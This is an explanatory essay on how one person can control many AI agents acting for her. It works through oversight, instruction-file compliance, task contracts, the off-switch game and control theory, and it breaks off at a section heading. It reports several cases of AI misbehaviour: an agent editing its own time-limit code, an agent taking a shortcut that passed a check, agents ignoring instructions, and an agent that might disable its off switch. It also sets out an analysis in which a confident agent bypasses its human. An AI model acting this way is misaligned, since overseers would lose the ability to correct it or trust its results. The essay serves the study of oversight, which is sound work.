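# Human control over many autonomous AI agents acting on one's behalf

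## What it means to control agents that act for you

An AI agent is a system that takes a goal from someone, plans the steps towards it and uses software tools to carry them out, with little instruction on each step. Agents answer email, buy things, book travel and write code. The person or organisation an agent acts for is its principal. Agents have spread quickly in programming. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025, and that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. People also run several agents at once. People disagree about whether one person can keep real control over them, partly because they mean different things by control.

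Suppose Ruth runs a small software company and has twelve agents. Three handle her email, two make purchases, two book travel and meetings, and five write and test code. The coding agents and one of the purchasing agents start more agents for large jobs, so on a busy afternoon Ruth may have thirty agents working for her, only twelve of which she has instructed herself.

### From a goal to an action

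Each of Ruth's agents is built around a large language model, the kind of program that also runs a chatbot. Software around the model gives it tools, such as a browser, a mailbox, a payment card or a command line. The model reads the goal and writes a plan. It then calls a tool, uses the result to choose the next call, and repeats this until it treats the task as complete. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop".

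Things can go wrong between the goal and the plan, or between the plan and the action. Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, calls this the goal-plan-execution gap. One of its examples is the AI Scientist, which the company Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research. When its experiments ran past the developers' time limit, the system was still pursuing the goal it had received, but it tried to extend the limit by editing the code when it should have made the experiments run faster.

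A subagent is an agent that another agent starts and instructs. In Anthropic's research system, a lead agent splits a question into parts, writes instructions for each part, starts several subagents that search in parallel, and combines what they return. Its instructions can be too vague. In early versions, the lead agent might tell subagents simply to research the semiconductor shortage. One subagent then looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Some early agents started 50 subagents for a simple query.

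The principal sees little of this. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, in the Claude Code manual, says that each subagent has its own instructions, tools and permissions, and returns only a summary to the main conversation. Claude decides when to start a subagent by comparing the task with the subagent's description. Two of the built-in subagents, which can read files but not change them, start without the file of the user's standing instructions because this is faster and cheaper. So a rule Ruth has written for all her coding work may not reach every agent doing it. Claude Code also has teams of agents that message one another directly, but according to Anthropic, the user can message any member without going through the lead.

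Delegating work to an agent involves more than dividing up tasks. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) count the transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability as part of delegation. Passi and Singh write that users delegate discretion as well as action. If Ruth asks a purchasing agent to replace a broken printer, she delegates the searching and clicking, but also the decisions about whether a refurbished model will do, how long the office can wait and whether the seller's terms are acceptable.

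Managers routinely delegate judgment to employees. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) points out that this works because employees learn the firm's priorities through training and long acquaintance, and managers can ask them whether they see why something matters. Neither method is reliable with an agent, so the principal has to write down reasons that a colleague would already know. The problem is worse with chains of subagents. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from the study of organisations for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. If every agent in a chain has a wide zone of indifference, a small misreading at the top passes all the way down without being questioned.

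### Three things called control

In the simplest sense, controlling an agent means being able to stop or redirect it. When OpenAI launched an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control", explaining that the agent asks permission before consequential actions and that the user can interrupt it at any time. Passi and Singh quote the announcement and object that a pause button is useless to someone who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to pause it.

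In a second sense, Ruth controls an agent if its behaviour responds to her reasons. If she started caring more about an old supplier's goodwill than about price, the agent would change its orders.

Control can also mean being answerable, in that others may properly ask Ruth to explain and justify what her agents did. Baum and colleagues distinguish this from blame. If her email agent sends a client's confidential draft to a rival, the client can demand to know why the agent had the draft, and Ruth owes an answer even if she took every sensible precaution.

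Ruth might be able to halt all twelve agents with one key even if none of them responds to her reasons. A well-instructed booking agent might respond perfectly to her reasons while she is on a plane and cannot stop it. She can also be answerable without having either of the other two kinds of control. Passi and Singh use the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" for people in that position, who are better placed to absorb the blame for a failure than to prevent it.

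### Tracking and tracing

The best-known attempt to combine these senses came out of the debate over autonomous weapons. Campaigners demanded "meaningful human control" over the use of force, a phrase that Wood (2026) traces to Richard Moyes of the pressure group Article 36, but for years nobody had a detailed account of what it required. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) based such an account on a theory from the philosophy of free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that a person is responsible for an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of that process and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

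The first is tracking, which requires the system to be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many devices or layers of software lie in between. If the reasons or the facts had been different, the system must have been set to behave differently to match. They illustrate a failure of tracking with an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies very well, but did so by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. A system like this may work well for a long time without tracking the relevant reasons. They compare it to a person acting under the influence of a drug or a phobia, whose mind causes the behaviour without rationally governing it.

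One of Ruth's purchasing agents could fail in this way. Ruth cares about speed, and for a year she is content because the agent orders from a supplier that delivers overnight. That supplier is also the cheapest. Then its deliveries slow to a week, and the agent keeps ordering from it because it had been choosing by price all along. Ruth could not have discovered this from any number of satisfactory orders while the cheapest supplier was also the fastest.

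Tracking can also fail more subtly, over many actions. Baum and colleagues imagine an agent that manages the correspondence of a professor who heads a research group. It has a decent reason for declining each meeting, such as a slot that is already taken or a marginal topic. Over a week, however, most of the people it turns down are students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The agent has responded to what the literature calls proximal reasons, which are close to the single act, but missed a distal one, the professor's commitment to teaching. Ruth's email agents could turn away most of her job applicants in the same way without sending one message that she would have stopped, so she would not discover the problem by checking messages one at a time, however carefully.

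Under the tracing condition, at least one of the people who design, deploy or use the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for it. In the military case that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe, the programmers know the weapon's limits but regard its use as the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overrate the weapon. No one meets both requirements, which leaves a responsibility gap.

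Ruth's coding agents fit this pattern. She knows that the company's software goes out in her name, but not that a subagent three levels down can read the file that stores the payment passwords. The agent's developers know that such things happen, but consider the set-up of her computers her responsibility. Her ignorance need not excuse her. On this account, a person can be responsible because of an earlier choice, as a drunk driver is because of the drinking, and someone who relies on a complex system has a duty to check beforehand that it will let her do what she ought to do. The system's designers also have a duty to make that check feasible.

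Wood thinks that the tracking condition is too strict. A thermostat cannot take into account that a colleague with a medical condition is about to visit and needs a warm room, yet its owner clearly controls it. If the owner forgets to turn it up, the failure is the owner's. Wood thinks someone can control a machine entirely through limits set before it starts, provided they know the machine well enough to predict roughly what it will do. Such a machine extends its user's will. He contrasts it with systems that give advice to which people defer, so that a human formally makes every decision but has in effect offloaded it to the system.

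He is surely right about thermostats, and a purchasing agent with five approved suppliers and a monthly spending limit is fairly similar. An email agent that may write anything to anybody is very different, because no simple setting limits the outcomes to ones Ruth could foresee. The disagreement is also smaller than it looks. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that simplifying the surroundings can satisfy tracking, for instance by giving self-driving cars their own lanes, and such a simplification is a limit set in advance.

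### What a person can understand

Both conditions presuppose that somebody understands the agent, and "understand" is about as ambiguous as "control". Ruth may understand the agent's objective (what it is working towards), its plan (the steps for getting there), or its mechanism (the computation inside the model that produces the plan). The objective she can read is the stated objective, which is the goal and constraints as written down for the agent. Training may have disposed the model towards a slightly different learned objective, for example when it has found ways to score well on a measure without doing what the measure was for.

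In the laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, scientists asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The correct procedure is to average each fly's speed and then average across the group. The agent's figures fell within the permitted tolerance, so it passed. The team discovered only on reviewing its method that it had used a single fly to represent all of them, and that this fly happened to be close to the mean. The result was "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The scientists knew the objective exactly because they had written it, but they were wrong about the plan. Why the model took the shortcut is a question about mechanism, which a list of its actions can't answer. Asking the agent is not much help either. Passi and Singh warn that models' explanations of their own steps are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard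 to detect.

### Oversight before, during and after

Passi and Singh break effective oversight into four components. Knowledge is a realistic idea of what the agent can do and where it tends to fail. Observation means seeing its intermediate steps and assumptions as well as its output. Control, in a narrower sense than those above, is the power to direct how the agent works by setting which tools and data it may use, which actions need confirmation, and which are forbidden. Intervention is stepping in to pause, redirect, undo or shut down before errors pile up. Intervention depends on the other three, but a confirmation button is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has been doing, and builders of the products they studied give intervention the most attention.

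People exercise control over agents at three moments. The first is before the agent starts, when they steer it by setting limits and giving guidance. The biologists argued at length over how much guidance to give. With a sparse prompt, the agent had to work out the method itself, and it did a little worse in one small trial. A detailed prompt cost more to run and risked "smuggling" in the solution, which would mean the biologists had done the interesting part of the work themselves.

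Monitoring happens while the agent works, and it is most effective when the person knows what to look for. The lead researcher on the project, who was checking an analysis of how flies walk, plotted the positions of the left and right front legs as two lines. A walking fly alternates its legs, so if the lines did not alternate, an earlier step had gone wrong. But the plot could still look plausible if every label was off by one frame, which can happen when two programming languages number video frames differently.

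People audit agents after they act by reading the action trace, which records tool calls, messages and changed files. Reading it can be laborious. A system of five agents exchanged 90 messages, a total of 7,230 words, to find which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. Ruth's twelve agents can together work far more hours in a week than she can.

The scheme goes back to the engineer Thomas Sheridan's description of how a person supervises an automatic system. As *Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) sets it out, the supervisor plans the task, teaches it to the machine, monitors, intervenes, and learns for next time. Baum and colleagues argue that with agents the emphasis has to shift to the planning and teaching at the start and the learning at the end, because watching every action would defeat the purpose of having an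 agent.

A human in the loop must approve an agent's actions before they happen, while a human on the loop watches and may step in. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) divides human involvement more finely into five user roles: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. It argues that the developer chooses the user's role, so even a very capable agent can be required to ask before each step. The paper's definition of "user" includes agents, so a subagent can have an approver with no human in the loop.

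In practice, people drift from being in the loop, where they approve each action, to being on the loop, where they monitor the agent and step in when needed. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises a study of millions of interactions, in which experienced users tended to let the agent run without approving each action but interrupted it more often when something looked odd. This may reflect good judgment, or it may be partly due to approval fatigue, the habit of approving requests without reading them.

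### Four views of Ruth's position

On one view, Ruth can control her agents if she can read their objectives, check them against what the agents do, and change them. Critics reply that understanding a system, however thoroughly, does not give anyone the means to direct it. Others would rely on hard limits and automatic checks, which hold whether or not Ruth understands the agents or is watching them. Still others think she should delegate less, and that companies and institutions should rebuild oversight so that whoever answers for an agent has the time, knowledge and authority to oversee it.

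They disagree on four questions that evidence can help answer. Do explanations help a person correct an agent that is going wrong? Do people notice harmful actions and stop them in time? How many agents can one person supervise? If Ruth controls each of her twelve agents, does she control what they do together?

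## The case for objectives that people can read and inspect

Ruth's agents may take several thousand actions in a week, far more than she can check. But they have only twelve objectives, and if each fits on a page, she can read them all in under an hour. On this view, she can control her agents if each has an inspectable objective, meaning a goal, with its priorities and limits, that she can read, check against the agent's behaviour and change.

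The main attraction is that one objective governs many actions. Canceling a bad order fixes only that order, but if Ruth corrects the purchasing agent's priorities, she changes every order it places from then on, and she can do it before anything goes wrong. Reading an objective can also expose a fault that no single action would. The professor whose agent kept turning students away would have learned little from the individual refusals, but he might have noticed that teaching was missing from a list of the agent's priorities. If a client demands an explanation, Ruth can also show what she told the agent to do.

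All this assumes that the text really governs the agent, which is much truer of some kinds of objective than of others.

### Plans that run as written

The link between text and behaviour is closest in agents that people build by hand. Bryson's *The Behavior-Oriented Design of Modular Agent Intelligence* describes a method for building robots and game characters. Separate modules hold the agent's skills, such as walking or recognising an obstacle, and a plan determines when the agent uses them. Bryson calls such plans POSH plans, for "parallel-rooted, ordered, slip-stack hierarchical". In *The Limits of Artificial Agency*, a set of lecture slides from 2026, she also calls them behaviour trees.

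A POSH plan has three kinds of element, including action patterns and competences. An action pattern is a fixed sequence, such as an artificial monkey getting a banana, peeling it and eating it. A competence is a list of steps in order of priority, each with a condition. For example, the monkey stops if it is full, eats a peeled banana if it has one, peels an unpeeled banana if it has one, and otherwise goes to get a banana. The program runs the highest-priority step whose condition holds, so a monkey that receives a peeled banana eats it straight away. A limit on retries stops the monkey from peeling bananas forever if a larger monkey keeps stealing them.

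The drive collection is at the top of the plan. The program checks it hundreds or thousands of times a second, and it never finishes. The monkey's drive collection has four lines: avoid anything looming, attend to loud noises, forage if hungry, and otherwise lounge around. The program follows the lines in order, so anyone who reads them can tell that a hungry monkey will avoid a looming object before it forages. To keep plans that readable, Bryson advises that a competence should usually have no more than five to seven elements, and that designers who need long conditions should move the work of recognising the situation into a module.

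*Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots* (Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson, 2017) presents ABOD3, an editor that lets people watch such a plan while the robot runs. Each element flashes when the program calls it, glows according to how often that happens, and then fades. A developer can trace an action back to the sensor reading that triggered it. A plan may involve thousands of calls a minute, so users can hide whole branches. For groups of robots, the paper suggests an overview that treats them all as one and shows averages. Rotsidis, Theodorou and Wortham later made an augmented-reality version, ABOD3-AR. *Improving robot transparency* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2017) reports that a live display helped untrained observers understand a robot.

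The drawback is the labour of designing such an agent. Bryson acknowledges that it does no planning of its own while it runs, so its designers have to supply the intelligence in advance. Nobody could write a plan like the monkey's for every letter that Ruth's email agents might receive. The agents can handle unexpected letters because they use a language model, but a language model does not execute its instructions line by line, and the text Ruth writes is only one influence on what it does.

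### Rules for language models

Developers write some of those texts. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which Ruth can read but not change, is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, built around a "chain of command" for instructions. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI explains that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, not one it wants models to pursue autonomously. It wants them to follow the spec and the applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, even when some people would disagree with the result. This should reassure Ruth, since an agent with a grand goal of its own might find reasons to overrule her.

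She can change her instruction files. Coding agents load these at the start of a session, usually under names such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, and *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) cites a count of more than 60,000 public GitHub projects that have one. *Agent READMEs* (2025), a study of 2,303 such files, found that they are generally long and difficult to read, although developers actively revise them. Different agents also support different formats. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam and colleagues, 2026) collected files in four formats from 1,000 projects. Someone who uses several agents may therefore have to keep several copies of the same rule consistent.

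In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents follow these instruction files by comparing 621 versions of the files with 6,541 code changes that agents made under them. They used one language model to extract individual instructions, about 24 from each file, and another to write small programs that tested whether a change complied. This gave results for 2,053 instructions. The average compliance rate was 59.8%, but the median was 100%, so agents followed at least half of the instructions every time those instructions applied, and followed the rest no more than about 20% of the time on average.

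This result is more useful to Ruth than uniform 60% compliance would be, because she could find out which instructions her agents ignore and enforce those in some other way. The measurements are rough, however. When the researchers checked a sample of the test programs by hand, only 71.3% tested the instruction correctly. And at least a quarter of the instructions that were clear enough to act on left no evidence in the finished files. For example, "Run the linter" tells an agent to run a program that looks for mistakes in code, but nothing in the code shows whether the agent ran it.

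*Evaluating AGENTS.md* is more encouraging about obedience, at least on set tasks. Agents followed the files well, and tested and explored more thoroughly as a result, but they did not solve significantly more tasks. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites a finding that such files raise running costs by over 20%. That is a poor bargain if Ruth only wants better code, but she may reasonably pay the extra for control over how the work is done.

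### Plans and contracts

Ruth can also ask to see a plan before an agent starts. Passi and Singh report that plan previews and "live plan" panes are now standard in agent interfaces. If the plan has the booking agent cancel her old flight before buying the new one, she can reverse the steps. Users seem to take plans seriously, since they reject far more plans than single commands. But agents often change their plans as they work. If the new flight sells out, the plan Ruth approved no longer describes what the agent is doing.

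A task contract is an objective written in a form that software can check. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) opens with the case of a team that deployed four research agents in late 2025. Two of the agents got stuck asking each other for clarification, and nobody noticed for eleven days, when the bill had reached $47,000. The team had set no budget or stopping condition.

Ye and Tan's contract has seven parts:

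- the inputs the agent may receive
- the output it must deliver
- the skills and tools it may use
- its budgets, such as money, calls to outside services and tokens (the units of text that a model processes)
- a time limit
- the criteria for success, each with a weight
- the events that end the contract whether or not the agent has succeeded.

The agent fulfils the contract when the weights of the criteria it has met add up to a set threshold. The contract can forbid an action by leaving out the tool needed for it. For example, a data analysis agent cannot make payments if its contract does not list the payment tool. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) describes a similar design with preset budgets. The "tight" budget allows five rounds of work and 30 seconds, and the "generous" one allows 30 rounds and five minutes.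 The design also sorts tools into four risk levels, from those that only read to those that execute code.

Contracts could help with the subagents that Ruth never instructs herself. Under Ye and Tan's conservation rule, the budgets an agent gives its subagents cannot total more than its own. In 50 trials with three research agents, no allocation broke the rule, but one agent used 56,000 tokens against a budget of 40,000 before the software stopped it. Such overruns can happen because the software can count a call's tokens only when the call ends. In another experiment, on 70 programming problems, contracts cut token use by 90%, and the success rate fell from 60.0% to 52.9%. The fall was not statistically significant, but with only 70 problems a real loss of that size would be easy to miss.

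A contract can be precise only about things that software can measure. Ruth can cap an order at $1,000, but she can't easily give the software a test for whether an old supplier feels neglected. She also needs some evidence of success besides the agent's word. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, argue that verification has to compare the actual state of things with the objective, and that asking the model whether it succeeded is not enough.

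### Ruth repairs an objective

Suppose Ruth writes this for one of her purchasing agents:

- Goal: buy the supplies and small equipment that staff request.
- Priorities: delivery by the date requested, then the lowest price.
- Limits: approved suppliers only, no order above $1,000, no more than $2,000 a month.
- If no offer meets these terms, ask Ruth.

A manager requests ten headsets by Friday. Two approved suppliers can deliver in time. One charges $63 each and accepts returns, while the other charges $60 and does not. The agent buys the $60 headsets, which saves Ruth $30, but they don't work with the company's computers and can't be returned, so she loses the $600 she spent on them.

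Because she can read the objective, she can find the fault in a minute. It doesn't mention returns, so the agent did what she had asked. She adds a line telling it to buy only returnable goods. But if returnable goods cost 5% more and she spends $1,500 a month, the new line costs her $75 a month, or $900 a year, which is more than she lost on the headsets. The line also prevents the agent from buying milk, so the agent asks her about milk every week.

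Ruth revises the rule to require returns only for equipment orders above $200. These orders total $500 a month, so the rule now costs $300 a year, which is worth paying if it prevents one such mistake a year. However, an agent looking for the lowest price now has a reason to split a $380 order into two of $190. Ruth can forbid that too. Each fix is easy to understand, but it makes the objective longer, and she has eleven others to maintain.

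### Objectives are always incomplete

Critics will say that Ruth can never finish this work. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) formalizes that worry. In its model, a person's utility U rises with each of L attributes of the world. Resources are limited, so beyond some point, more of one attribute means less of another. The agent is given a proxy objective that includes only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L, and maximizes it.

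Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement. Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, so utility is 16, and that none can fall below zero. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, utility rises to 20, when all four attributes stand at 5. The system keeps shifting resources because the sum of revenue and engagement is still rising. It ends with those two at about 7.1 each and the others at zero, and utility has fallen to about 14.1, lower than at the start.

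The theorem generalises this under two conditions. First, for any level of utility, the set of feasible states with at least that utility must be compact. Loosely, this means that pushing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable, which is typical when every attribute has diminishing returns. Second, at least one attribute that the objective omits must be able to fall far enough. Then, for any level of utility, however low, a sufficiently low floor on that attribute guarantees that the agent will eventually drive utility down to that level or below. This holds whichever attributes the objective mentions and however the agent optimises.

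The theorem concerns an agent that pursues a fixed objective without end. Ruth's purchasing agent has a monthly budget and stops when the headsets arrive, so the theorem does not imply that it will ruin her. But the model may help explain why an omission that was harmless with a mediocre agent can become harmful with a better one. The better agent searches harder for savings and finds more of them by sacrificing things Ruth forgot to mention.

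*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that such gaps are fundamental, not merely the result of poor engineering. Contracts between people have gaps too, but people take into account what their community regards as wrong. Ruth's office manager would not buy stolen headsets, even though nobody has told him not to.

Supporters of inspectable objectives can answer with the second half of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper, which considers remedies. If the agent could leave everything unmentioned unchanged, any gain on a suitable objective would be a real gain, but it is hard to protect a large and unknown set of things. The person can instead update the objective at regular intervals. This fails if the agent may sacrifice any amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain, and the safest choice is then to switch it off at once. But if the agent wastes nothing and the objective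 mentions the attributes that currently matter most to the person, small gains on the objective are also real gains, so long as the person issues a new objective before the agent has moved too far.

So the mathematics supports objectives that people can revise, but only if the agents change things slowly enough for Ruth to notice and rewrite their objectives. The model also assumes that she sees the whole state of the world at each step, including the attributes she left out, whereas in her office she doesn't discover that returns matter until the headsets don't work.

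### The model may have learned a different objective

A POSH plan is itself the program, so reading it is enough to know the agent's priorities. A language model's learned objective may differ from its stated one. OpenAI acknowledges in the *Model Spec* that its production models do not yet fully reflect the document. Readers learn what OpenAI is training its models to do, but have to find out separately how well the training has worked. Ruth likewise has to check whether a model follows the instructions she wrote. A model rewarded in training mainly for finishing tasks might complete a doubtful purchase when her objective requires it to ask.

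People can check an objective against an agent's behaviour, as Voria and colleagues did for some two thousand instructions, but past behaviour covers only the situations that have come up. One of Ruth's agents chose suppliers by price, and because the cheapest supplier was also the fastest, a year of orders was consistent with putting either price or delivery first. The written objective puts delivery first, so Ruth can test the agent with a trial order in which the cheapest supplier is slow. Without a stated objective, she would not know what to test for. Even with one, she can test only for the differences that occur to her, and reading the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting, is not a dependable substitute for testing.

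### Good objectives, poor execution

An agent with the right objective can still fall into the goal-plan-execution gap. It may make a wrong assumption early on, or accept a false result from a tool, and base the rest of its work on it. The agent that treated one fly as representative of the whole group was working towards exactly the goal the biologists had set.

They could have written the method into the objective and required an average for each fly first. Passi and Singh see a dilemma in how much to specify. An agent given little guidance has too much discretion, but users who spell out every important detail take on an unreasonable burden and lose the benefit of delegating.

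Another task at the same laboratory suggests a partial solution. An agent had to decide when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was moving. The lead researcher liked a simple rule that counted the leg as on the ground at speeds below 20 and as moving at speeds above 20. A trained classifier could have used more information and might have been equally valid, but he could see the threshold on a graph and check it. Ruth could likewise require her purchasing agent to list the price, delivery date and return terms of each large purchase in a table. She could then inspect part of the execution as well as the objective, but she would have more to read, and the original attraction was having only twelve things to read.

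### An agent that is unsure what Ruth wants

Some researchers assume that any written objective will be wrong somewhere. In an assistance game, the agent aims to do what the person wants, but it is uncertain what that is and treats her behaviour as evidence. Such an agent has a reason to ask questions and to let her switch it off.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows why with a simple model. An agent considering an action can take it at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human either allow it or switch the agent off. Switching off is worth zero. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) treats this as a game of incomplete information, in which chance fixes the value of the action and only the human knows it.

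Suppose the purchasing agent estimates that an order has a 70% chance of being worth $100 to Ruth and a 30% chance of costing her $150. If it buys at once, the expected value is $70 minus $45, or $25. If it asks, and Ruth always decides correctly, she allows the good order and blocks the bad one, so the expected value is $70, which is $45 more. The agent would have a reason to ask even if it were 95% sure the order was good.

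Everything depends on Ruth's judgment. Suppose that she makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, whether the order is good or bad:

| Agent's confidence that the order is good | Buy at once | Ask, if Ruth is never wrong | Ask, if Ruth is wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | $25 | $70 | $58.50 |
| 95% | $87.50 | $95 | $84.75 |
| 100% | $100 | $100 | $90 |

At 70% confidence, the agent should still ask Ruth unless she is wrong more than about 39% of the time. At 95%, it does better to bypass her. A completely certain agent has a reason to bypass her if she makes any mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch.

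The result therefore fails when the human's decisions don't reliably reflect what is good for her, which can happen even if her judgment is good. If Ruth is tired and approves every request without reading it, asking is worth $25, the same as buying at once, so the agent no longer has a reason to ask.

Designers cannot solve this by making agents as uncertain as possible about the objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that an agent that is too uncertain becomes less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They also note that their agent can learn about the objective only from the human's decision. An agent with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself.

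The off-switch game also doesn't answer the worry about learned objectives, since it assumes that the agent is trying to benefit Ruth. Such an agent also lacks some of the advantages of inspectable objectives, because it acts on its own estimate of what she wants, which changes as it observes her. She can't read that estimate and delete a line from it, though she can correct it by answering questions.

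## The objection that understanding an agent does not give control over it

Suppose a tool could show Ruth everything inside her purchasing agent, including the objective it learned in training. She finds that it prefers cheap suppliers to fast ones. But another company trained the model and she has no way to retrain it, so the preference remains. Critics of inspectable objectives think that people who use agents are often in this position, and that better inspection would not change that. They give several arguments, some much better than others.

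### Seeing a state and moving it

The simplest argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- Controlling a system requires being able to change what it does.
- Knowing a system's state and the rules it follows does not in itself enable anyone to change what it does.
- So someone can understand a system completely without controlling it.

Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering things like aircraft and chemical plants, has separate terms for understanding a system and controlling it. A system is observable if someone can work out its internal state from its outputs. It is controllable if the available inputs can bring it to any chosen state. Engineers often describe a system by the equations x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) and y(t) = Cx(t), where x is the state, u is the operator's chosen input, and y is what she can measure. The matrix A describes how the state changes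 on its own, B how the input affects it, and C which parts of it she can see.

Suppose Ruth's mail program tells her only how many messages are waiting for an answer, x₁. Half of them lapse each week without anyone doing anything. Meanwhile, other companies' sales agents send x₂ new ones, and they send 10% more every week. Ruth can change the backlog by u messages a week, where a negative u means that her agents clear some. So:

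x₁(t+1) = 0.5x₁(t) + x₂(t) + u(t)

x₂(t+1) = 1.1x₂(t)

In matrix form, A = [[0.5, 1], [0, 1.1]], B is the column [1, 0], and C = [1, 0].

Ruth never sees x₂, but she can work it out. If the backlog was 200 last week and is 200 again now, and her agents cleared nothing, then 100 messages lapsed and 100 arrived. The test for observability stacks C on top of CA, which gives [[1, 0], [0.5, 1]]. This has rank 2, so two readings are enough to recover both numbers. The test for controllability puts B next to AB, which gives [[1, 0.5], [0, 0]]. This has rank 1, and the row for x₂ is all zeros, so although Ruth knows exactly how many sales messages are coming, no input of hers can change that number.

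One such example refutes the claim that understanding always brings control. Ruth can still use her knowledge of x₂ to cancel its effect on the backlog. She holds the backlog at 200 by setting u to 100 − x₂, so when 110 messages arrive, her agents clear 10. Ten weeks after the flow was 100 messages a week, it reaches 259, and the agents have to clear 159. After a year they have to clear about 14,100 a week. If they can clear at most 500 a week, the method fails in week 19.

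In *Autonomy*, Wheeler adopts the philosopher Daniel Dennett's general point that nobody controls a thing by controlling every force that acts on it. A good footballer cannot control the wind, but if she knows how it is blowing, she can allow for it and perhaps even use it to score.

How much this helps depends on whether the part Ruth cannot reach is growing. If the sales agents sent 10% less each week, she could ignore them. Similarly, if her purchasing agent has a mild, steady preference for cheap suppliers, she can take the slow ones off the approved list and do nothing more. But an agent that kept finding new ways to trade speed for savings would need more and more corrections.

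The argument also does not refute all of the earlier view, because an inspectable objective is by definition one that Ruth can change as well as read. The critics are right when changing the text does not change the behaviour, as with many of the instructions that Voria and colleagues found agents mostly ignored.

### More situations than responses

Another argument is that a person may have too few possible responses to keep the outcome where she wants it, however well she understands the situation. Different situations call for different responses, and understanding a situation does not give her new ones.

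W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, made this precise in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He imagines a game played on a table of outcomes. One player, the source of disturbances, picks a row. The other, the regulator, sees the row and picks a column. The outcome is the entry where the row and column meet.

Suppose Ruth's agents can run into 64 kinds of situation, and she has eight responses, such as approve, refuse, pause and undo. Ashby assumes that a response never leads to the same outcome in two different situations. Her eight responses can then produce any given outcome in at most eight of the 64 situations, so there must be at least 64/8 = 8 different outcomes, even if she always knows what has happened and picks the best response. To get the same outcome every time, she would need at least 64 responses.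 Ashby calls this limit the law of requisite variety. He usually measures variety in logarithms, which turns the division into a subtraction, so 6 bits of situations minus 3 bits of responses leaves at least 3 bits of outcomes.

The law is a theorem about tables, so no invention will overturn it, but its assumption about columns is strong. In one of Ashby's exercises, a butler expects one of three guests. Mr A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs B only gin or brandy, and Mr C only red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar holds whisky, gin and sherry. The butler can please whoever comes with just two bottles, gin for Mrs B and sherry for either man. If each response can give the same outcome in up to k situations, Ruth's minimum falls from 8 to 8/k, and with k = 8 she might achieve the same outcome every time. Much office work is like this, since "Ruth will call you on Monday" is an adequate reply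 to a great many letters. Even eight outcomes may not be a problem, because Ruth may be content with all of them.

Some disturbances need no response. *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the law as V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K, where V(E), V(D) and V(R) are the varieties of the outcomes, disturbances and responses, and K is the variety that passive buffering absorbs. If Ruth keeps a month's supply of printer paper in a cupboard, she doesn't need to respond to most late deliveries.

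The law is more worrying when one person faces many active opponents or helpers. In another of Ashby's exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. He can dictate orders at 500 bits a minute for 12 hours a day. Even with complete intelligence about the divisions, he could issue only 360,000 bits of orders a day, less than 4% of their combined ten million. Ashby also applied the law to Hitler, whose power of regulation over Germany "amounted to just 1 man-power", although people commonly called his control total.

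This is true only of what a dictator regulates in person. Ashby distinguishes the regulator from a controller, who decides what the outcome should be and gives the regulator orders. If the regulator is perfect, the controller has complete control and needs only enough capacity to name the target. Ruth could be such a controller, naming twelve targets while her agents supply the variety needed to reach them. Supporters of inspectable objectives hope for this kind of control, which depends on the agents actually pursuing the targets she names.

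Understanding matters here too, because a regulator who makes the same move whatever happens does not reduce the variety of outcomes. If Ruth cannot tell the 64 situations apart, she cannot match her eight responses to them, so having eight is little better than having one.

### Rules that do not allow prediction

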